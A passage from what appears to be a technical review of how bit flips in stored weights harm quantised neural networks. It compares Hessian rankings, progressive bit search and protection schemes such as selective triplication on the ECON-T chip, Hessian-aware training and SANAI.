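Flipping almost any of the largest weights did no harm, although picking the largest weights had worked well on 8-bit image classifiers. The kind of flip may explain the difference. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* defines a flip as reversing the weight's sign, and if its 8-bit tests also reversed signs, the largest weights would have changed the most. The models also differ in other ways, so this explanation needs a direct test.

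The one-pass version did better than weight size alone on two of the models. Its sensitivity term uses the squared gradient as an easily computed approximation of the Hessian's diagonal, so the result gives some indirect support to curvature scores. But the gradient is of the summed outputs on a random input, not of the loss on real data.

Progressive search looks weak on Llama-2-7B partly because of the test. The search chooses each bit to do harm in a network that earlier flips have already damaged, so many of the bits it chooses may do little alone. Even so, it was the only method that found damaging bits in Gemma-2-2B. An engineer who ran only the other four methods would have seen 256 nearly harmless flips and could easily have judged the model robust.

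Curvature may also reflect a layer's position without a separate rule about early layers, although on the CIFAR-10 network the Hessian order barely beat the order in which the software stores the weights. The Hessian's off-diagonal entries show which flips reinforce each other, so an engineer could estimate each pair's combined effect instead of limiting flips to one per kernel.

The FKeras list doesn't use that information, but the eigenpairs already contain an approximation to it. After each choice, a program could compute Hᵣδ, where Hᵣ is the rank-r Hessian, and use it in place of Hδ in the formula above to pick the next bit. With ten eigenpairs and 960 flips on ECON-T, this takes at most a few hundred million multiplications and no runs of the network. In the toy loss, this method picks 1b after 1a. The method would still rely on curvature at the original weights, so it should work better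 for a few small flips than for many large ones.

### Scales, biases and other small tensors

All of these comparisons concern weights, but a network quantised to integers also stores scale factors, each often shared by a whole layer, and sometimes a zero point, an integer subtracted from every weight before scaling. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) points out that flipping a bit of a scale factor or zero point changes every weight in the layer, instead of just one as with an ordinary integer weight.

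Gongye and Fei, in *One Flip Away from Chaos* (2024), found that one flip in a scale factor can reduce a quantised network to random guessing. They flipped one bit at a time in the saved file of a small digit classifier and ran each altered file on the device it was made for. For roughly a fifth to a quarter of the file's 47,000 bits, the flip caused a crash, a frozen system or a substantial loss of accuracy. The file contains instructions and settings as well as weights, so even a perfect ranking of weight bits would cover only part of what can fail.

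Bit flips in biases can be just as damaging. Integer-only chips usually store biases in 32 bits because they add them to 32-bit running totals. Flipping a high bit of such a bias can push a whole channel of outputs to its limit on every input. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, measured the effect of random bit flips in six image and speech classifiers. The expected squared change in the network's raw outputs was between 65 and 12,000 times larger for the median 32-bit bias tensor (a stored array of numbers) than for the median 8-bit one. For ResNet-18, the median loss of accuracy was 75 percentage points after a flip in a high-precision tensor and zero after a flip in the quantised weights.

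Random tests mostly miss these bits because the 8-bit tensors hold between 90.3% and 99.8% of all the bits. They can still matter when radiation causes the flips. If 0.2% of the bits each did 65 times as much squared harm as each of the others, they would account for more than a tenth of the expected total squared harm. Abumandour and colleagues found that flips in the high-precision tensors of four language models did more harm than flips in the quantised weights. This is consistent with *RIFT*, where 41.2% of the critical faults were in normalisation layers, which rescale a model's intermediate values and have very few parameters.

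In other storage schemes, one flipped bit changes more weights. *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models* (2026) reports how many weights change when one stored bit flips in a layer of Llama-3-8B. Without quantisation, 1 weight changes, and with AWQ, a common quantisation method, 70 do. With a scheme that generates weights from stored seeds, 16.77 million change in simulation, which is nearly the whole layer.

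A curvature estimate can cover scale factors at little cost. If a flip multiplies a layer's scale by f, every weight in the layer changes by (f − 1) times its value, and the curvature term is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(f-1)^2\,\theta_\ell^{\top}H\,\theta_\ell,$$

where θ_ℓ contains the layer's weights and zeros elsewhere. One Hessian-vector product per layer gives the estimate for every bit of the scale factor. It is only a rough guide, since f can be enormous, but there are so few scale factors that an engineer can usually test all their bits directly.

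Weng and colleagues' count for ECON-T leaves out 24 biases, which add only 144 bits. Testing each of those bits alone on 20,000 inputs takes 2.9 million forward passes.

### Exponent bits in larger models

Large models often keep some or all of their weights in floating point, where the exponent bits have the most effect on a weight's value. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, flipping one well-chosen top exponent bit reduced each of three language models to zero accuracy on mathematics problems. In one of them, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a single random exponent flip reduced accuracy to 6%. Random sign flips did far less damage, and the same model still scored 70% after 27 of them.

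Exponent flips aren't always this destructive. Rakin and colleagues report that one random flip of a top exponent bit can disable a float32 ResNet-18. But Levy and colleagues saw no drop in accuracy from one such flip in either of their digit classifiers, and VGG lost 0.61 of its accuracy on average after 140 flips. The direction of the change may explain part of the difference, since a ReLU can mask a huge negative value but not a huge positive one.

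Ranking bits by step² × curvature would sensibly put the top exponent bits first, but it couldn't reliably rank those bits against each other. The estimated harm from multiplying a weight by 2¹²⁸ is enormous for almost any nonzero curvature, while the actual harm depends on whether the value reaches the output. A list that covers only sign bits would miss the exponent bits.

### The missing comparison

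No published study seems to have compared the Hessian's top k bits with progressive search, *RIFT* or the largest-weight rule on the same network. Wang and colleagues test five methods on the same models, but none uses the Hessian. *RIFT* has no Hessian baseline either. Weng and colleagues compare the Hessian with other rankings, but they flip the bits one at a time. Baldi and colleagues compare flipping the top-ranked bits only with random flips.

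ECON-T Medium, the 6-bit network, is the natural place for the experiment because Weng and colleagues have already measured every single-bit flip. On several trained copies, an engineer could measure the EMD on fresh inputs for k = 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 after flipping the bits chosen by:

- the FKeras list
- the mixed order, using the Hessian diagonal
- the greedy method based on eigenpairs
- the oracle ranking of single-bit harm
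- progressive search, repeated with different batches of inputs
- the largest-weight rule, with and without its limit of one flip per kernel
- random MSBs, with as many tries as the most expensive method could afford

The oracle ranking separates the two errors. If flipping its top k bits does much more harm than flipping the top k bits of the FKeras list, better weight scores or a better bit order would improve the test. If progressive search does much more harm than flipping the oracle's top k bits, the extra harm comes from interactions between bits, which no ranking of single bits can capture.

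The experiment also needs a true worst case to compare against, which can be found for k = 2 by testing every pair of sign bits. The 2,120 sign bits form about 2.25 million pairs. At one second per pair, testing them all would take 26 days on one machine, and the work divides easily among several. This would identify the worst pair of sign bits and show how far each method falls short of it.

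## Using the result to protect or retrain a model

An engineer can use the ranking to protect the top-ranked bits, or retrain the network so that fewer of its bits are dangerous. Using curvature to decide what to protect predates FKeras. *Hessian-driven unequal protection of DNN parameters for robust inference* (2020) derived a Hessian-based score for choosing which weights to protect and which can vary widely. The score can be computed without the full matrix. The errors in that work came from manufacturing differences between memory cells rather than bit flips.

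### Triplicating only some of the bits

ECON-T's majority vote over three copies of each weight bit, called triple modular redundancy, masks any single wrong copy. The two extra copies are an overhead of 200% on every bit protected this way. Weng and colleagues call this particularly costly for ECON-T, which has an area budget of 4 mm². Triplicating only the most dangerous bits costs less. For ECON-T Medium, the 6-bit network with 12,720 weight bits, the storage works out as:

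| Share of bits protected | Bits protected | Extra bits | Total stored | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 12,720 | 0% |
| 32% (the more harmful half of the sensitive bits) | 4,040 | 8,080 | 20,800 | 64% |
| 63.5% (every sensitive bit) | 8,080 | 16,160 | 28,880 | 127% |
| 100% | 12,720 | 25,440 | 38,160 | 200% |

Not triplicating the bits whose flip does no harm saves 24% of the storage that full triplication needs. Protecting only half of the sensitive bits saves 45%. The voting gates also take up area, roughly in proportion to the number of protected bits.

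The chip also has to repair any copy that disagrees with the other two. Without repair, at the expected fault rate, about 7% of copies would be wrong after four hours, and about 1.4% of bits would have at least two wrong copies out of three. A fully triplicated network would then have about 180 wrong bits, compared with 890 in an unprotected one. ECON-T repairs its copies, so a bit goes wrong only if a second copy flips before the chip corrects the first, which should be extremely rare.

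### The FKeras multi-bit experiment

Weng and colleagues extended their 14,000 trials of 960 random flips to the four protection levels in the table, leaving protected bits unflipped. Only 13.4% of the trials ended without an error when no bits were protected, and protecting every sensitive bit prevented all the errors. They plot the result for 32% protection but don't give the number in the text.

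With 63.5% of the bits protected, about 350 of the 960 flips in a typical trial still go through, all of them on bits that are harmless when flipped alone. No errors occurred in 14,000 trials, which puts the true error rate below about 0.02% at 95% confidence, so random combinations of harmless bits almost never do harm in this network. An attacker could still search the 4,640 unprotected bits for a harmful combination that random trials would be unlikely to find. The simulation also assumes that a protected bit can't flip.

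Weng and colleagues chose the protected bits from their exhaustive single-bit tests, so the experiment doesn't test the Hessian ranking. An engineer who has run those tests doesn't need the ranking.

The first 8,080 entries on the Hessian list would have protected every bit in the top three positions and 1,720 of the 2,120 fourth bits, leaving every fifth and sixth bit exposed. Weng and colleagues report that this network's sensitive bits are spread fairly evenly over the six positions, with somewhat more in the top two, so the Hessian list would probably have left a couple of thousand sensitive bits unprotected. If any rise in EMD counts as an error, many trials that had no errors under the original protection would have had one.

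However, the missed bits do little damage. Sign bits account for 71% of the total harm from all single flips. If the harm shrinks by the same factor from each bit position to the next, the fifth and sixth bits together account for less than 1%. Whether the Hessian list is good enough for protection therefore depends on how large a rise in EMD the experiment can tolerate.

At the 32% level, the weight score hardly matters, because the first 4,040 entries of a bit-first list contain every sign bit and nine tenths of the second bits, whatever the order of the weights. An engineer could also triplicate the sign bits alone, which needs no ranking, adds 33% to the storage and covers that 71% of the summed harm. The Hessian can improve on this rule mainly when the engineer can protect fewer than 2,120 bits, or when the list mixes bit positions.

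Another reason to protect whole bit positions is that ECON-T's weights can be reloaded but its circuits can't be changed. If physicists retrain the encoder, the dangerous weights may be in different places, and triplication designed around the old ranking would then protect the wrong ones, while the sign bits would still be in the same positions. On an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured, the engineer could change the protection along with the weights.

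### Protecting against combinations of flips

Single-bit harm can be a better guide to protection than to the stress test. In the toy loss with three 4-bit weights, the worst pair of flips is 1a and 1b, the top two bits of weight 1, which together raise the loss by 4.5. Suppose the engineer can protect two bits:

| Bits protected | How the engineer chose them | Worst remaining pair | Rise in loss |
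|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, 1b | the worst pair | 2a, 1c | 2.6 |
| 1a, 3a | FKeras score, r = 3 | 2a, 1c | 2.6 |
| 1a, 2a | largest single-bit harm | 1b, 2b | 1.5 |

The best choice here is to protect the two bits that do the most harm when flipped individually, because flipping either one would raise the loss by 2. The curvature ranking gives the right pair to protect, although flipping both bits together was a weak stress test.

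After protecting the top-ranked bits, the engineer should repeat the stress test on the remaining bits. If the test used only the same ranking, both the protection and the test would miss a dangerous bit with a wrongly low score. Flipping random unprotected most significant bits, or running progressive bit search on the unprotected bits, gives a more independent check.

### Training for lower curvature

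Pranto, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Aware Training for Enhancing DNN Resilience to Bitwise Corruptions in Their Parameters*, try to make the network itself less sensitive. Their 2025 preprint, the source of the earlier comparison with HERO, gives most of the details below. They add a penalty on the Hessian trace to the usual loss, so that in outline the training objective is

$$L(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathrm{tr}(H),$$

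where λ sets the strength of the penalty. It was 1 for networks that classify handwritten digits and 0.01 for one trained on CIFAR-10. In fixed-point storage, lowering the trace also lowers the estimated average harm of a random flip.

They call a weight erratic if flipping one of its bits can cut accuracy by more than 10%:

| Network | Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, with penalty | Erratic weights, ordinary | Erratic weights, with penalty |
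|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaseNet | digits | 98.73% | 98.66% | 48.3% | 38.8% |
| LeNet | digits | 99.61% | 98.91% | 46.6% | 34.6% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 92.43% | 93.68% | 40.1% | 33.6% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.13% | 75.09% | 43.4% | 36.6% |
| DeiT-tiny | ImageNet | 72.19% | 71.93% | 43.7% | 36.8% |

The number of erratic weights fell by between 16% and 26%. Pranto and colleagues also report 20–50% fewer bits that destroy 90–100% of the accuracy when flipped individually. They describe the changes in ordinary accuracy as negligible, which is fair for BaseNet and DeiT-tiny, but ResNet-50 lost a full percentage point on ImageNet, which might matter to some users.

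These tests used float32 weights and covered every bit only in both digit classifiers. Testing all the bits of ResNet-18 would have taken 503 days, so the tests covered only its exponent bits, and for the ImageNet networks only the top exponent bit. In BaseNet, that bit accounted for about 93% of the flips that lowered accuracy by more than 10%. The results therefore mostly concern enormous changes to a weight, where curvature should be least reliable. The penalty might work better for fixed-point weights, whose flips are much smaller, but these experiments didn't test that.

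Resistance to progressive bit search improved more. The search needed 31 flips instead of 13 to reduce ResNet-18 to random guessing on ImageNet, and 29 instead of 11 for ResNet-50. Chance could explain some of the improvement, since Rakin and colleagues' five searches of one unchanged network needed from 8 to 31 flips. The comparison needs repeated searches with different batches of images.

The training setup leaves some doubt about how much of the improvement comes from the penalty. For BaseNet, LeNet and ResNet-18, ordinary training used the SGD optimiser, while training with the penalty used RMSProp. ResNet-50 was fine-tuned from a trained network, with the penalty computed only on the last layer. Even so, the share of erratic weights fell by 6.0 percentage points in the convolutional layers and 5.4 in the fully connected ones. The last-layer penalty may have changed the earlier layers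 indirectly, but extra training with a different optimiser could have changed them too. Repeating the training without the penalty, by setting λ to zero, would separate the two explanations.

Rescaling two successive ReLU layers can also lower a network's trace without changing its output or making it safer. If the first layer's curvatures add up to 8 and the second's to 2, multiplying the first layer's weights and biases by √2 and dividing the second layer's weights by √2 makes both sums 4, so the trace falls from 10 to 8. In float32, flipping a sign or exponent bit changes a weight in proportion to its size, so those flips do about as much harm as before. This might be one reason methods that favour flat loss surfaces do so little against float32 flips.

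The penalty slows training considerably. The digit classifiers took four to six times as long to train, and one pass over the training data for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 took 342 seconds instead of 36. For ResNet-50, applying the penalty only to the last layer kept the increase to about 19%, while applying it to the last four layers more than doubled the time.

The penalty also flattened layers near the output more than those near the input. In ResNet-18, the share of erratic weights fell from 44.9% to 25.8% in the fully connected layer, but only from 40.1% to 33.6% in the convolutional layers. That would be a drawback for ECON-T Medium, where Weng and colleagues found the more harmful flips among the first 180 weights.

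Retraining can reduce the storage that other defences need. RADAR stores a signature for each group of weights and checks it while the network runs. On an ordinary ResNet-20, RADAR restored accuracy to 81.1% after an attack, using groups of 8 weights and 8.2 kilobytes of signatures. On the retrained network, it restored accuracy to 80.9% with groups of 64 weights and 3.2 kilobytes. Retraining should come before selective triplication when the two are combined, because it changes the weights and the bits must then be ranked again.

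### Does flatness depend on the dataset?

*From Arithmetic to Logic* derives a network's expected error from the way the network stores and combines its numbers. It objects to explaining robustness by flat minima, the explanation Baldi and colleagues give for low-precision networks, because a minimum that is flat on one dataset may not be flat on another. Flatness therefore describes a trained network on particular data and doesn't establish that the architecture is robust.

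Take a neuron that multiplies its inputs x by weights w and adds up the results. The weights are B-bit two's complement integers, and each bit flips independently with probability p. If y is the correct output and y′ the corrupted one, the expected squared error is

$$p(1-p)\,\frac{4^B-1}{3}\,\lVert x\rVert^2 \;+\; p^2\Big(\sum_i x_i(1+2w_i)\Big)^2.$$

The fraction in the first term is the sum of the squared place values. The second term comes from the average shift in each weight. Flipping all the bits of an integer w changes it by −(1 + 2w), so flipping each bit with probability p changes it by −p(1 + 2w) on average.

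For a single neuron, this formula agrees with the curvature estimate. If the loss is the squared output error, the curvature for weight i is 2xᵢ², so flipping a bit with place value V adds V²xᵢ² to the loss when the neuron starts at its minimum. Summing this over all the bits and multiplying by p gives the first term of the formula when p is small. The two disagree for whole networks, where the Hessian measures how much the change affects the loss of a particular trained network on particular data.

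The paper concludes from this analysis that lower precision, sparser connections, bounded activations and fewer layers make a network more resilient. For fixed-point weights, the conclusion about precision depends on the range each format covers. Going from 6 to 8 bits multiplies the first term by 16, but if both formats cover the same range of real values, the smallest step is a quarter as large and the factor of 16 cancels. At equal range and equal p, this formula predicts that precision has almost no effect. The paper derives separate results for quantised and floating-point weights.

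The extreme case of all four trends is a network that uses lookup tables instead of numerical weights. Each table uses its K binary inputs as an address and outputs the bit stored there. With K = 6, the table has 64 entries, so flipping one entry changes the table's output for only one of the 64 possible input patterns, and only between 0 and 1.

The paper reports experiments on MLPerf Tiny, the benchmark suite that also supplied the CIFAR-10 network in the FKeras study. The trends across width, depth, precision, activations and sparsity were consistent with the theory. Lookup-table networks stayed stable at fault rates where floating-point networks failed sharply. The formulas assume that bits flip independently, but the paper acknowledges that one physical fault can corrupt many bits together. It also says that nobody has yet shown that purely lookup-based models can replace large convolutional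 networks or transformers.

The objection is a sound warning about general claims. Pranto and colleagues tested each network on the dataset it was trained on, so their results don't resolve it. Resolving it would require measuring curvature and identifying harmful bits on one dataset, then doing both again on another.

The objection is weaker for a chip like ECON-T, which does one job on one kind of data. An engineer needs to know which bits are dangerous on the data the chip will receive, and the structural formula can't identify them without a model of how the rest of the network uses each neuron's output. But if the data change, a ReLU unit that was always off may switch on, and weights that had zero curvature can then become dangerous. Recomputing the scores on newer data and comparing the top-ranked bits with those from the old list would reveal many such changes.

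### Choosing layers by fault injection

Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, rank layers for protection by measured accuracy loss, without computing curvature. They flip 2% of the bits in one layer at a time and record how far accuracy drops. They then select layers, largest drop first, until they reach a chosen share of the weights, and protect only the top three to five bits of each weight in those layers.

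This measures the damage from large flips directly, including ReLU effects that the Hessian misses. It needs only a few runs per layer, so preparing the largest image classifier took a few minutes. But the ranking is coarse, because every weight in a chosen layer gets the same protection. Sorting by total drop can also favour a large layer over several small ones that are more fragile for their size. Rahaman and colleagues report that the fragile layers in their networks were mostly early or narrow, which limits this problem.

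The protection scheme uses an error-correcting code instead of storing three copies. The stronger version of the code adds 88 check bits to every 48 protected bits, an overhead of 183%, which is close to that of triplication. The check bits occupy the low-order bits of weights in the robust layers, so the scheme needs no extra memory. Only about 48% of the weights can be protected before the check bits spill over into the protected layers.

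Rahaman and colleagues protected 19% of the weights in an 8-bit ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, then flipped 12% of the bits. Accuracy was 93.1%, compared with 95.1% without faults. But the faults hit only the protected layers, not the layers holding the check bits. They consider this realistic for low supply voltage and deliberate memory attacks, but radiation can hit the check-bit layers too. When faults at the same rate also hit those layers, accuracy was 89.3%, still far above the unprotected network's 10.8%.

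They also tested a lighter code, which protected 10% of the weights, against 500 flips from progressive bit search. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 kept 94.9% accuracy, compared with 10.1% without protection. On ImageNet, its accuracy fell to 1.5% because of flips in the other 90% of the weights, even though the code corrected every fault in the protected ones.

For attacks on language models, Rahaman and colleagues replace the injection test with a gradient score, the sum of |gⱼθⱼ| over a layer. HASHTAG squares the same product instead of taking its absolute value. Ranking by weight size alone never selected the small attention layers that the attacks target, and the models collapsed as if unprotected. The gradient score selected those layers even when only 10% of the weights could be protected.

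Choosing which layers to protect suits networks with many layers that differ in fragility. ECON-T Medium has two layers, and the dense one holds over 90% of the weight bits, so protecting it would mean protecting nearly the whole network. Scoring each weight is more useful for this model. Triplication also suits the chip's speed better, because ECON-T must finish each compression within 25 nanoseconds and a majority vote needs only a few gates. SANAI's hardware checker is fast enough to read weights as they load, but it only detects errors, and software must correct them.
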